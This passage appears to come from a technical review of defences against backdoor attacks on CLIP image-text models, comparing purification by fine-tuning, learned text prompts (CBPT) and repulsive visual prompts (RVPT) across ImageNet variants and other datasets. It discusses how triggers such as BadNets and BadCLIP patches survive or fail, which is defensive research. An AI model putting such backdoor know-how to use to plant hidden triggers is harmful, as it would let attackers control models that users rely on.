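Using borrowed captions lowered accuracy by another four to five points but did not raise the average ASR. Similarly, in Wei and colleagues' image classifiers attacked with BadNets, data from another source mainly reduced accuracy.

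The results behind the average vary widely between attacks. SBU worked better than COCO against BadNets and worse against Blended, and Bansal and colleagues found the same. In their experiment, the ASR for BadNets was 2.5% with SBU and 29.31% with COCO, while for Blended it was 19.74% with SBU and 0% with COCO. The two teams used different models and purification settings, so their agreement suggests that each collection works better against some triggers than others, though neither team explains why.

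The comparison between CC3M and the other collections is less reliable. Liang and colleagues' main paper gives the size of the clean CC3M set as 100,000 pairs, but the supplement gives 10,000. If the smaller number is right, the other collections had roughly ten times as much data, which could have offset any disadvantage of using a different source. BadCLIP's ASR without a defence is also given as 99.27% for the COCO run, instead of 98.81%, so that run may have used a different poisoned model.

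Neither paper tested plain fine-tuning with captions from another dataset. Both measured success on ImageNet, so their experiments change the source of the purification data but not the test domain.

### Why BadCLIP survives

BadCLIP keeps an ASR of about 80% or more with all three collections. Liang and colleagues designed its patch so that clean fine-tuning would not contradict the backdoor, and the supplement gives a short mathematical argument for this. Suppose that one step of fine-tuning with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'=\theta-\eta\nabla L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)$. The effect on the backdoor loss $L_{\text{bd}}$, which is low when the trigger works, is approximately

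$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)$$

The step slightly strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, which makes their product positive, and weakens it if they point in opposite directions.

The formula covers only one small step, and the supplement assumes without proof that the product is not negative. This assumption is based on the claims that triggered images resemble real bananas in the model's feature space and that the defender's bananas resemble those in the original training data.

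Captions from another collection make the second part of that claim less accurate, so they should weaken the attack. The ASR fell only from 89.60% to 87.21% with SBU and to 79.96% with COCO, probably because bananas look much the same in every collection of photographs. COCO also has "banana" among its labelled object categories. A collection of drawings, or one without bananas, would be a stricter test of the assumption.

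*CleanerCLIP* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tried to break the link through the captions instead. For a small part of the clean data, it created a shortened caption that keeps the meaning and a false one in which an adjective, verb or noun is replaced at random. Training then pulls the image towards the true caption and away from the false one. The paper reports that the ASR for BadCLIP was 52.02% lower than with CleanCLIP.

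Xun and colleagues took the pairs for both poisoning and fine-tuning from CC3M, and their abstract mentions only ImageNet as a test set, so that result doesn't establish whether the method would work with captions from another source. Attacks have advanced since then. *BadCLIP++* claims a near-perfect ASR with 0.3% of the training data poisoned, in experiments covering eleven datasets and nineteen defences.

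### Borrowed captions or labels from the task

Defenders who have labelled images from their own task could tune on those instead of on image–caption pairs from elsewhere. Bansal and colleagues tuned the image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet images, which reduced the ASR of their four attacks to between 0% and 0.17% and raised accuracy to about 41%. With only 5,000 images, the ASR was 0% but accuracy was 12.7%, lower than before tuning. They suggest that the model had forgotten much of its earlier training, which would partly explain the low ASR.

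Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of data in an appendix. They don't name the attack there, but the figures for their own defence match their main result for BadCLIP. They also ran each version with a feature-repelling loss, which pushes the tuned model's image features away from those of the backdoored model.

| Whole-model tuning | ASR | CA | ASR with repelling | CA with repelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
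| CC3M pairs, contrastive loss | 92.50% | 54.50% | 18.23% | 54.66% |
| ImageNet labels, classification loss | 10.09% | 60.71% | 0% | 59.22% |

According to Zhang and colleagues, the result with CC3M was weak because features that help match CC3M images to their captions do not necessarily help classify ImageNet pictures. But tuning on the same captions with the repelling loss cut the ASR to 18.23%, so the training objective matters as well as the source of the data.

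The first row also needs caution because its ASR of 92.50% and accuracy of 54.50% are exactly what Liang and colleagues reported for plain fine-tuning against BadCLIP. Zhang and colleagues may have copied these figures, although their unpoisoned CLIP had an accuracy of 62.01% and Liang and colleagues' had 59.69%, which suggests that they used different versions of the model. The general finding has better support, since Zhang and colleagues' own run of CleanCLIP on 250,000 CC3M pairs left an ASR of 89.70% for BadCLIP.

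The table doesn't show that tuning on labels removes the model's open-vocabulary ability. The classification loss requires a new final layer with one output for each ImageNet class, so the user can no longer add a class by writing a caption. Zhang and colleagues record only a "no" for open-set capability and don't measure how well the tuned encoder would work on other datasets.

The comparison changes the images, the type of label and the loss at once. Contrastive tuning on ImageNet pictures with template captions would keep the loss the same, so any remaining difference from CC3M would come only from the images and captions. It would also preserve CLIP's ability to handle new classes.

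## Learned text prompts tested on shifted ImageNet sets

A defender can also leave both of CLIP's encoders as the attacker left them and change only the text prompts. Kong and colleagues do this with Class-wise Backdoor Prompt Tuning (CBPT), which learns new prompts from labelled ImageNet photographs. They also test CBPT, plain fine-tuning and CleanCLIP on shifted versions of ImageNet.

### How the method works

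The model's probability for each class, $p(k \mid x)$, has the same form as with ordinary learned text prompts, except that each class $k$ has its own vectors $V_k$ instead of a shared set $V$.

Tuning on clean pictures can't make these prompts resist a trigger, so the method creates a substitute trigger. An inner loop searches for a faint pattern $s$ that shifts the model's prediction for a picture $x$ towards a different class. The defender doesn't know the real target class, so the method uses a simulated one, $t'$.

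A contrastive loss guides the search. Such a loss is low when the altered picture lies close to a chosen "positive" example and far from "negative" ones. In its usual form, with $a$ for the vector of the altered picture, $a^+$ for the positive example and $a^-_j$ for the negatives,

$$L_{\text{CL}}(x,s) = -\log \frac{\exp(a\cdot a^+/\tau)}{\exp(a\cdot a^+/\tau)+\sum_j \exp(a\cdot a^-_j/\tau)}$$

The positive example is a real picture of the simulated target class. Kong and colleagues choose the farthest such picture because it pulls the altered picture deeper into the class's region.

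An outer loop then adjusts the prompts, using the pattern $s^*$ that the search found:

$$\min_{V_1,\dots,V_K}\; \lambda_1 L_{\text{bn}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{adv}}(x,s^*,y,t') + \lambda_3 L_{\text{align}}(x,s^*,y) \qquad \text{subject to } s^* = \arg\min_{\|s\|\le\rho} L_{\text{CL}}(x,s)$$

The benign loss $L_{\text{bn}}$ keeps the model accurate on pictures with and without the pattern:

$$L_{\text{bn}} = -\log p(y\mid x) - \alpha \log p(y\mid x+s)$$

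The adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ uses both the true class $y$ and the simulated target $t'$, while the alignment loss $L_{\text{align}}$ uses only $y$. Together, they are meant to stop the model from assigning the target class to the part of feature space that the pattern reaches, without disturbing the parts that ordinary images occupy.

In the main experiments, CLIP has a ResNet-50 image encoder, and the defender has 16 pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each prompt has four learned vectors. The weights $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are 1, 0.4 and 0.4. Training runs for 20 passes over the pictures in batches of 32, and the first five passes use only the benign loss. Each search for a pattern starts from zero and takes ten steps.

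Although Kong and colleagues stress that prompt tuning has few trainable parameters, separate prompts for 1,000 classes have about 2 million, because this version of CLIP represents each text token with 512 numbers. That is about six times as many as in Zhang and colleagues' visual prompts, and the extra parameters make it easier for the prompts to fit peculiarities of the tuning photographs.

The size of the substitute trigger is unclear. Kong and colleagues limit its $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values, to 6/255. A 224 by 224 pixel picture has 150,528 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1 and the limit covers the whole picture, an evenly spread pattern could change each value by about 0.015 of a brightness step, far less than the rounding in an ordinary image file. If the limit applies to each value separately, the pattern could change each one by up to six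 steps.

Even at six steps, the pattern is much fainter than a BadNets patch or a Blended pattern at 20% strength, so CBPT doesn't reconstruct the attacker's trigger. It can work only if the faint pattern moves pictures to roughly the same part of feature space as the trigger does.

### Results on ordinary ImageNet photographs

The matched test used the ImageNet validation set and seven attacks, all with "banana" as the target class. CBPT cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 85.17% to 0.39%, and the average clean accuracy (CA) barely changed, from 58.87% to 58.86%. The table also gives the ASR for two variants, one that chooses the positive example at random and one that chooses the closest.

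| Attack | CA | ASR, farthest example (CBPT) | ASR, random example | ASR, closest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 58.88% | 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.26% |
| Blended | 59.13% | 0.32% | 2.62% | 2.61% |
| SIG | 59.01% | 0.97% | 4.46% | 7.43% |
| SSBA | 58.51% | 0.17% | 0.84% | 0.73% |
| WaNet | 59.17% | 0.35% | 2.06% | 8.27% |
| TrojVQA | 58.12% | 0.27% | 0.59% | 3.28% |
| BadCLIP | 59.18% | 0.54% | 7.61% | 24.71% |

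CBPT's largest gain over the other defences was against BadCLIP, where plain fine-tuning left an ASR of 95.68% and CleanCLIP left 94.44%. Against the five attacks that put a trigger only in the image, CleanCLIP left an average of 14.6% and CBPT about 0.4%. Another team's paper, *Perturb and Recover* (2026), lists a similar ASR for CleanCLIP against BadNets (14.2%, down from 99.2%), so Kong and colleagues don't seem to have used an unusually weak version of CleanCLIP.

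BadCLIP's ASR ranges from 0.54% to 24.71% across the three CBPT variants, which use different positive examples. Clean accuracy differs by only about half a point across the variants, so a defender cannot use it to choose between them. CBPT's advantage over whole-model tuning does not depend on which positive example is used, since even the weakest variant's ASR against BadCLIP is about 70 points lower than CleanCLIP's.

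The number of learned vectors has less effect on the ASR. With a single vector per class, the ASR was 0.82% for BadNets and 3.42% for both SIG and BadCLIP. With 16, it was below 0.5% for all three, but clean accuracy was three to five points lower than with one. Kong and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt gives the class name less weight in the caption, which weakens the links to both the trigger and the correct pictures.

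CBPT keeps the undefended model's accuracy but lacks the gain that prompt tuning normally brings. On an unpoisoned CLIP with the same type of image encoder, ordinary learned prompts raise ImageNet accuracy from about 58% to 63% with 16 training images per class.

Kong and colleagues also reduced the purification data to eight, four, two and one picture per class. They report that one picture per class was enough to remove the BadCLIP backdoor effectively. This helps a defender with little data, but the pictures still came from the same dataset as the test pictures.

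### The cross-domain test

For the cross-domain test, Kong and colleagues tuned the prompts on ImageNet photographs and tested them on the four ImageNet variants. They conclude that the shift has minimal impact on their defence. As evidence, they give the rise in ASR between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2:

| Defence | Rise in ASR on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|
| CBPT | 0.12 points |
| CleanCLIP | 2.55 points |
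| Plain fine-tuning | 3.31 points |

These are the only cross-domain numbers in the main text, and they come from the mildest of the four shifts. A bar chart also shows results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A for two attacks, BadNets and SIG, but not on ImageNet-Sketch. Kong and colleagues refer readers to their supplement for further results.

They don't state which attack the three rises refer to. This matters for the smallest rise, 0.12 points, which is only about 12 of ImageNet-V2's 10,000 pictures. If the attack was SIG, the ASR went from 0.97% to 1.09%, a difference that could easily be due to the choice of test pictures. If it was BadNets, the ASR went from 0.08% to 0.20%, which is still very low but two and a half times the original value. The other two defences start from much higher ASRs, so their larger rises in percentage points don't show that their protection weakened more.

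The comparison also depends on what data the other defences used. Kong and colleagues write only that plain fine-tuning used a clean dataset and that CleanCLIP builds on plain fine-tuning. If that dataset was the same set of ImageNet photographs, with captions made from the class names, all three defences were tested under the same shift. If it was web pairs from CC3M, ordinary ImageNet was already a new domain for the two baselines. Their rises on ImageNet-V2 would then reflect its slightly harder pictures more than a shift away from the purification data.

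The chart leaves out BadCLIP and TrojVQA, the two attacks that whole-model tuning handles worst. It also shows only the ASR, not accuracy on the new images. Ordinary learned prompts give some idea of how that accuracy might change. The next table compares the accuracy of an unpoisoned CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder when it uses the handwritten caption "a photo of a" and when it uses eight learned vectors, shared by all classes and tuned on 16 ImageNet photographs per class.

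| Test set | Handwritten caption | Learned prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 58.18% | 63.27% | +5.09 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 51.34% | 55.76% | +4.42 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 33.32% | 33.44% | +0.12 |
| ImageNet-A | 21.65% | 22.38% | +0.73 |
| ImageNet-R | 56.00% | 55.62% | −0.38 |

Nearly all of the gain carries over to ImageNet-V2, but almost none carries over to the other three sets. The learned captions work better than handwritten ones on photographs like those used for tuning, but no better on sketches. A defence that works by adjusting captions could likewise protect well on ImageNet-V2 and less well on sketches. The analogy is imperfect, because protection from a trigger and ordinary accuracy depend on different boundaries between classes, but it is a good reason not to use ImageNet-V2 in place of the harder sets.

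No independent tests of CBPT appear to exist. The opening comparison in *Perturb and Recover* covers its own method, CleanCLIP and RoCLIP. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* compares its method with CleanCLIP, CleanerCLIP, ABD and the method from *Perturb and Recover*. Neither comparison includes CBPT, so the evidence that it transfers to new domains comes from the team that designed it.

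### Why a new boundary might hold for sketches

Kong and colleagues attribute their results to changes in the boundaries between classes. They say the new prompts change which class the model assigns to the features that a trigger produces, which leads the model to ignore the trigger. They illustrate this with Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the parts of a picture that contribute most to a class's score.

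The heat maps are weak evidence that the model ignores the trigger. A class's score depends on both the image and the class's caption vector, so new captions change the heat map even when the image encoder is unchanged. CBPT freezes the image encoder, so a trigger still moves the image vector as it did before the defence. Zhang and colleagues attribute CLIP's weakness to these image features, which triggers can easily reshape, and no text prompt can repair them.

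Whether the protection transfers then depends on where triggered pictures land. As before, let $\hat g_k$ be the caption vector of class $k$, scaled to length one, and let $t$ be the real target class. Let $r$ be the average vector of many triggered photographs. The vector of any one triggered picture can then be written as $r + e(x)$, where $e(x)$ is its difference from that average. The attack on picture $x$ fails if at least one class $k$ scores higher than the target:

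$$\big(r + e(x)\big)\cdot\big(\hat g_k - \hat g_t\big) > 0$$

The second part of this product can't be lower than $-\|e(x)\|\,\|\hat g_k - \hat g_t\|$. The attack is therefore certain to fail when

$$\frac{r\cdot(\hat g_k - \hat g_t)}{\|\hat g_k - \hat g_t\|} > \|e(x)\|$$

Learned text prompts can change only the left side, which is the distance from the average triggered photograph to the boundary between class $k$ and the target class. The right side is how far this particular photograph lies from that average.

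This gives a reason to expect the protection to carry over when the trigger is strong. The encoder may capture little besides the trigger, as in Bansal and colleagues' poisoned model. If it does so for sketches as well as photographs, a triggered sketch is embedded close to a triggered photograph, and $e(x)$ is small for both. Prompts that move the boundary safely past $r$ would then protect sketches too, even though the defender never tuned on them. This could explain a small rise in ASR for BadNets.

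If all triggered pictures have nearly the same embedding, the model gives nearly all of them the same label. New prompts can change that label from "banana" to something else, which brings the ASR close to zero, but they can't recover the true classes. An attacker could no longer choose the label but could still make the model misclassify nearly any picture. Clean accuracy and the ASR wouldn't reveal this, so researchers would also need to report accuracy on triggered pictures.

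For the prompts to recover the true class, $e(x)$ must contain enough information about the original picture. Triggered pictures are then more spread out, and triggered sketches may lie some distance from triggered photographs, so a boundary fitted to photographs may miss them. The inequality above is only a sufficient condition, so the defence could still work in such cases, but there would be no general reason to expect it.

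*Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* describes a different kind of defence, which flags triggered pictures while the model is in use. A language model writes two sets of texts for the classes, one with relevant descriptions and one with random changes. The vectors of triggered pictures were insensitive to the difference between the two sets, which suggests that rewriting captions by hand would be a poor defence. This does not contradict CBPT's results, because CBPT optimises its vectors against a substitute trigger and does not limit them to real words.

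BadCLIP's triggered pictures are harder to separate with a new boundary because they resemble real bananas. Kong and colleagues rely on the remaining difference between triggered pictures and real pictures of the target class, and the ASR of 0.54% suggests that this difference is large enough to separate them on photographs. On drawings, the narrow gap could leave triggered images on the banana side of the boundary or put genuine drawings of bananas on the other side.

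The second kind of error would barely change the reported numbers. Bananas make up one in a thousand ImageNet pictures, so a model that never recognised a banana would lose at most 0.1 points of accuracy and have an ASR of zero. The benign loss discourages this error, because the purification data include 16 photographs of bananas, but they include no drawings. Reporting the accuracy on target-class pictures in each domain would show whether the error occurs.

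These checks would take little compute. CBPT never changes the image encoder, so researchers can compute the vectors of all triggered photographs and sketches once and reuse them with any set of prompts. They could then compare the spread of $e(x)$ on the two domains and measure the distance from $r$ to each boundary before and after tuning.

### Classes without a learned prompt

CBPT learns a separate prompt for each class in the tuning data. The four ImageNet variants use only ImageNet classes, so every class in them has a prompt, but the defence can't transfer directly to a dataset with other classes.

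A user who adds a class must write its caption by hand. If all the classes are new, every caption is handwritten and the image encoder is still poisoned, so the model is as vulnerable as it was without the defence. The defence also does nothing for systems that take only the image encoder, because they don't use the learned captions. These include large vision–language models such as LLaVA, which can answer questions about pictures. *Perturb and Recover* notes that CLIP's image encoder is an essential part of these models.

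A single prompt shared by all classes could at least be used with new class names, but how well such prompts suit new classes varies a great deal, even without a backdoor. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) includes tests of CoCoOp, in which a small network generates a shared prompt from each image. The researchers tuned it on some of the classes in each dataset and measured accuracy on those classes and on the rest.

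| Dataset | Classes used for tuning | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Food101 (dishes) | 90.26% | 90.93% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 98.19% | 93.12% |
| ImageNet (objects) | 76.05% | 69.39% |
| DTD (textures) | 75.60% | 50.46% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 91.14% | 47.54% |

Part of each gap may arise because some classes are harder to tell apart than others. These models had no backdoor, so the figures measure only accuracy. A shared version of CBPT would face a further difficulty because it would have to move the boundary around an unknown target class with the same few vectors that every other class uses.

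The defender could instead tune new prompts for each new task. Kong and colleagues' results with one picture per class suggest that this might need very little data. But the defender would have to repeat the tuning with clean, labelled pictures from the new task whenever the list of classes changed, and the tuning data would again match the test data.

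## Learned visual prompts tested on new domains, datasets and classes

Visual prompts change the image vector but not the captions, so a user can keep the purified image encoder and write captions for new classes. Kong and colleagues' class-specific text prompts don't allow this. Zhang and colleagues tuned their defence, Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning (RVPT), on ImageNet and tested it on other datasets and on the ImageNet variants. They also tried tuning it without the target class.

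### Perturbation resistivity

The defence starts from a measurement of how much a disturbance changes CLIP's image features. Let $h_l(x)$ be the features of picture $x$ after layer $l$ of the image encoder, and let $x'$ be a disturbed copy of the picture. Perturbation resistivity is the cosine similarity between the two:

$$\text{PR}_l(x) = \cos\big(h_l(x),\, h_l(x')\big)$$

A resistivity of 1 means the disturbance did not change the direction of the features. At the last layer, resistivity is the quantity Bansal and colleagues measured as a distance. Converted to resistivity, their results are 0.80 for the clean CLIP, 0.19 for the poisoned CLIP and about 0.72 after CleanCLIP.

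Zhang and colleagues used several disturbances, including the trigger, and found that resistivity was low in CLIP's deeper layers. Their comparison model was a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. They conclude that CLIP encodes many features beyond those that predict a given dataset's classes, and that a trigger can easily reshape these features. CLIP may encode the extra features because it is trained on web captions, which can mention details that a classifier for 1,000 kinds of object could ignore, such as the background, a logo or the style of a drawing.

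Low resistivity can't be a full explanation of backdoors, since small classifiers trained only on labels can also have an attack success rate (ASR) close to 100%. Resistivity also measures how far the features move but not in which direction. Write $\hat f$ and $\hat g$ for image and caption vectors scaled to length one, $y$ for the true class and $t$ for the target. If the disturbance is the trigger, the distance between the clean and triggered image vectors is $\sqrt{2-2\,\text{PR}}$, with PR taken at the final output. The true class is then certain to stay ahead of the target when

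$$\frac{\hat f(x)\cdot(\hat g_y-\hat g_t)}{\|\hat g_y-\hat g_t\|} \;>\; \sqrt{2-2\,\text{PR}(x)}$$

The left side is the distance from the clean picture's vector to the boundary between the two classes. The right side is 1.27 at a resistivity of 0.19 and 0.63 at 0.80, and even 0.63 is a large distance for vectors of length one. But a clean CLIP with a resistivity of 0.80 has no backdoor, because the trigger doesn't move its features towards "banana" in particular.

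Raising resistivity lowers the right side, which limits the trigger's effect, but it does not help with unfamiliar images whose clean margin is already small.

The kind of disturbance also matters. In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared two backdoored CLIP encoders, both with "mushroom" as the target class. One encoder's trigger was BadCLIP's patch in the bottom right corner, and the other's was a faint pattern over the whole picture, from the BadVision attack. For each of 256 ImageNet pictures, they searched for the disturbance that moved the image vector furthest, without using the trigger or the target class. One search could change every pixel slightly, and the other could replace a 32 by 32 pixel square in the centre.

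The table shows how many percentage points each disturbance added to the average probability of "mushroom", compared with a random starting pattern of the same kind.

| Backdoor | Change to the whole picture | Patch in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| BadVision (spread over the picture) | 30.61 | 0.03 |
| BadCLIP (patch) | 0.11 | 3.43 |

The target class rose more than any of the other 999 with the matching kind of disturbance, but ranked only 218th for BadVision and 147th for BadCLIP with the wrong kind. A model could therefore seem resistant in tests with faint noise and still respond to a patch. Even the matching patch raised the target's probability by only 3.43 points, far less than a real trigger would, so the search found a weak version of the backdoor at best.

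### The feature-repelling loss

CLIP's transformer encoder cuts a picture into pieces, represents each piece as a vector and passes these vectors through a series of blocks. In deep visual prompt tuning, the defender adds a separate group of learned vectors at several blocks. With $B_l$ for a frozen block, $E_{l-1}$ for the vectors that enter it and $P_l$ for the learned ones,

$$E_l = B_l\big([P_l;\, E_{l-1}]\big)$$

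The block mixes information between all its input vectors, so the prompts can change how it processes the picture even though its weights stay the same. RVPT puts prompts in the later layers, where resistivity is low. The captions keep the manually written template "a photo of a" followed by the class name.

Plain visual prompt tuning minimises only the cross-entropy loss, which is low when clean pictures get a high probability for their correct class. This tuning barely affects the backdoor. Against BadCLIP, it lowered the ASR on ImageNet from 99.83% to 98.14% according to the paper, or to 96.66% according to the conference slides by Zhang and colleagues.

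Since a defender can't identify the backdoor features, RVPT tries to discard every feature that the classification task doesn't need. Each clean picture goes through the encoder twice, once without prompts to give the original features $h_l(x)$ and once with them to give $\tilde h_l(x)$. Let $S$ be the set of later layers and let sim measure how alike two sets of features are. The feature-repelling loss is low when the new features differ from the old ones:

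$$L_{\text{FR}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{l\in S} \text{sim}\big(\tilde h_l(x),\, h_l(x)\big), \qquad L_{\text{RVPT}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{FR}}$$

The cross-entropy $L_{\text{CE}}$ requires the new features to identify the ImageNet classes, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the second loss pushes them away from the old features. The method becomes plain prompt tuning if $\alpha$ is too small, and it can also destroy features needed to identify the classes if $\alpha$ is too large.

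FST and D3 take the same approach to ordinary classifiers, but they push the weights away from their old values. RVPT pushes the features instead, so it acts more directly on what the trigger changes.

The loss doesn't guarantee that unneeded features disappear, however. Suppose a picture's original features consist of a part $p$ that ImageNet classification needs and a part $q$ that it doesn't, at right angles to each other and with lengths 0.6 and 0.8. If sim is the cosine similarity, the possibilities compare as follows (the numbers are invented):

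| New features | Similarity to the original | Resistivity if the trigger acts only on $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| $p+q$ (unchanged) | 1 | As before |
| $p$ ($q$ discarded) | 0.6 | 1 |
| $p-q$ ($q$ reversed) | −0.28 | As before |

Reversing $q$ satisfies the loss better than discarding it, but leaves the features just as sensitive to the trigger. It might still lower the ASR, because the trigger would now push pictures in a different direction. The prompts may be unable to reverse $q$ fully, because the frozen blocks limit their effect. The improved resistivity that Zhang and colleagues report after tuning is better evidence against reversal, because it fits discarded features and not reversed ones.

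### Results on ImageNet photographs

In the matched test, RVPT's ASR for BadCLIP was far below those of the alternatives:

| Defence against BadCLIP | ASR on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83% |
| Plain visual prompts | 98.14% |
| CleanCLIP | 89.70% |
| RVPT | 2.76% |

The comparison with plain visual prompts is the most informative because both methods tune prompts on labelled pictures from the task, so nearly all of the improvement must come from the feature-repelling loss. CleanCLIP differs in its source of data as well as its method. The repelling loss also helped without prompts, when Zhang and colleagues tuned the whole model on captions.

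BadCLIP's ASR was lower, at 0.54%, after Kong and colleagues used text prompts, but they defended a different version of CLIP, with a ResNet-50 image encoder. That result and the 2.76% come from different poisoned models, so they don't show which kind of prompt works better.

### Tuning without the target class

A defender who doesn't know the target class may have no pictures of it. When Zhang and colleagues removed the target class from the purification data, the attack success rate stayed low.

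This result is expected from the method's design. The search for CBPT's substitute trigger uses real pictures of a simulated target class, but the feature-repelling loss uses no target. It penalises old features in every picture, and the model doesn't need to respond to a patch to recognise dogs, chairs or bananas.

As with Lee and colleagues' distilled students, the ASR could also be low because the model no longer recognises the target class. RVPT has some protection against this, because the frozen text encoder still produces a caption vector for "banana", but only accuracy on banana images without the trigger would show whether the model still recognises them.

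### Caltech101 and OxfordPets

In the cross-dataset test, Zhang and colleagues tuned the prompts on ImageNet and tested them on OxfordPets and Caltech101, which contains photographs of about 100 kinds of object. For BadNets, the ASR with the prompts was 2.32% on Caltech101 and 2.86% on OxfordPets. Without a defence, the ASR on OxfordPets was 86.83%, so the prompts kept most of their protective effect on the new set of classes.

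A small effect of the trigger probably remains. OxfordPets has 37 breeds, so a model that got every picture wrong and spread its mistakes evenly over the other 36 would choose the target breed 2.78% of the time. The measured ASR of 2.86% is higher, even though the model gets most pictures right. Mistakes between breeds are not evenly spread, and a model could confuse other white breeds with the target, the samoyed. But Zhang and colleagues report other ASRs as low as 0.30% on this dataset, so confusion between breeds does not have to produce an ASR near 3%.

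Clean accuracy was about five to six points lower than when Zhang and colleagues tuned the prompts on the test dataset itself. Part of the gap arises because prompts tuned on pets learn to tell breeds apart, which prompts tuned on ImageNet can't fully learn to do. The ImageNet prompts may also have discarded features that help with pets. Only this loss of features is damage, and the model's accuracy before purification is a better baseline for measuring it.

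Prompts learned without a repelling loss can also lose accuracy on new classes. *CLIP-Inspector* tested CoCoOp on an unpoisoned CLIP over ten datasets, and accuracy averaged 82.19% on the classes used for tuning and 70.29% on the others. The gap was 20.68 points for a dataset of flowers, but on OxfordPets accuracy was 0.98 points higher on the other classes. These figures are only a rough guide, because CoCoOp learns text prompts and its tuning and test classes came from the same dataset, but they suggest that a gap of five or six points is not unusual for learned prompts. Tuning plain visual prompts on ImageNet and testing them on the same two datasets would isolate the repelling loss's effect on accuracy.

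Caltech101 and OxfordPets are also fairly easy tests. Both contain photographs, and ImageNet includes more than 100 breeds of dog, so prompts tuned on it have to preserve many of the features that distinguish breeds. Classifying satellite images or close-ups of textures depends on features that matter much less for recognising ImageNet's objects. CoCoOp's largest losses on new classes were on datasets of those two kinds.

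### The four ImageNet variants

For the cross-domain test, Zhang and colleagues applied the ImageNet prompts to all four variants. The results for BadCLIP were:

| Test set | Classes in the dataset | ASR after RVPT | Difference from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2.76% | |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,000 | 3.43% | +0.67 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,000 | 1.67% | −1.09 points |
| ImageNet-R | 200 | 6.75% | +3.99 points |
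| ImageNet-A | 200 | 12.84% | +10.08 points |

The rise on ImageNet-V2 is small, but it is larger than the choice of test pictures would normally produce, since the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 points. On ImageNet-A, the attack succeeded more than four times as often as on ImageNet. A defender who had tested only on ImageNet would have expected about 200 successful attacks among 7,500 pictures, but the measured rate corresponds to more than 900.

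The ASR doesn't rise with visual distance from the tuning photographs, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain why some images lose protection. Sketches look less like photographs than anything in ImageNet-A does, yet the ASR on them was lower than on ImageNet itself.

The number of possible answers may explain part of the pattern, since the two datasets with 200 classes, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, have the highest ASRs. If Zhang and colleagues limited the model's answers to each dataset's classes, as is usual for these two, their higher ASRs are partly due to the shorter list rather than a weaker defence.

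The number of classes can't explain why ImageNet-A is so much worse than ImageNet-R, because both have 200. A possible explanation is that clean margins are likely to be small on ImageNet-A's difficult photographs. The strength of the attack may also differ, as it did for BadNets without a defence.

BadCLIP's patch could also be weaker on drawings. The attack relies on triggered pictures resembling real bananas, and a line drawing with a coloured patch may resemble a photograph of a banana less than a photograph with the same patch does. This is a guess, but it would explain the low ASR on sketches even if the prompts don't protect them especially well.

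### Accuracy lost on difficult photographs

The protection costs a good deal of accuracy on some new domains. For the model with a BadNets backdoor, clean accuracy on ImageNet-A was:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Correct pictures out of 7,500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.47% | about 2,360 |
| CleanCLIP | 25.71% | about 1,930 |
| RVPT | 16.52% | about 1,240 |

RVPT lost nearly half of the correct answers, while CleanCLIP lost less than a fifth. The slides describe CLIP as robust to domain shift, but RVPT removes much of that robustness on this dataset.

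Zhang and colleagues explain that the prompts discard features that are useless on ImageNet but needed on other datasets. The loss function supports this explanation, because it rewards removing any feature that doesn't help with ImageNet's classes, whether that feature responds to a trigger or is useful only for another task.

The design of ImageNet-A also supports this, because Hendrycks and colleagues selected pictures for which the features learnt from ImageNet are misleading or insufficient. CLIP does better on these pictures partly because it has other features to draw on. RVPT makes CLIP rely more on the features that help classify ImageNet, which makes it more like the classifiers that ImageNet-A was designed to fool. Accuracy is therefore likely to fall more on ImageNet-A than on an ordinary set of new photographs.

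Overfitting is another possible cause, since the tuning set has only 16 photographs per class. Tuning on that few photographs doesn't always cause a large loss. Ordinary learned text prompts slightly raised an unpoisoned CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A. Visual prompts may be more harmful, however, because they change the image features and text prompts don't. To separate the two causes, researchers could tune visual prompts on the same photographs with several values of $\alpha$, starting from zero. If discarded features are responsible, accuracy on ImageNet-A should fall steadily as $\alpha$ rises, while accuracy on ImageNet changes much less.

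The lost accuracy and the high ASR on ImageNet-A may have the same cause, since removing features that identify the true class also shrinks the clean margin. If so, a stronger repelling loss could raise resistivity and still fail to lower the ASR on difficult images. The evidence is only suggestive, because the accuracy result comes from a model with a BadNets backdoor and the ASR result from one with a BadCLIP backdoor.

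Zhang and colleagues also tested the defence on image captioning and on retrieval, which means finding the picture that fits a text or the reverse. These tasks are a harder test of the explanation than classification is, because a caption may depend on how many people are in a scene, what they are doing and what is behind them, and ImageNet labels capture few of these details. The quality of untriggered captions and search results therefore matters as much as the ASR.

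GARD, the defence that Wang and colleagues built on their comparison of disturbances, raises resistivity without pushing the features away from their old values. It fine-tunes the model with the ordinary contrastive loss and adds a penalty for each of the two kinds of disturbance:

$$L_{\text{GARD}} = \lambda_{\text{cm}} L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_g\big(1-\cos(f(x^g), f(x))\big) + \lambda_p\big(1-\cos(f(x^p), f(x))\big)$$

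Here $x^g$ is the picture after the worst whole-image change that the search found, and $x^p$ is the picture with the worst patch. Each penalty is one minus the resistivity to that disturbance. Training moves the disturbed picture's vector towards the clean picture's vector, which it treats as fixed. Features that don't help to classify ImageNet pictures can therefore survive training if they stay stable when the picture is disturbed.

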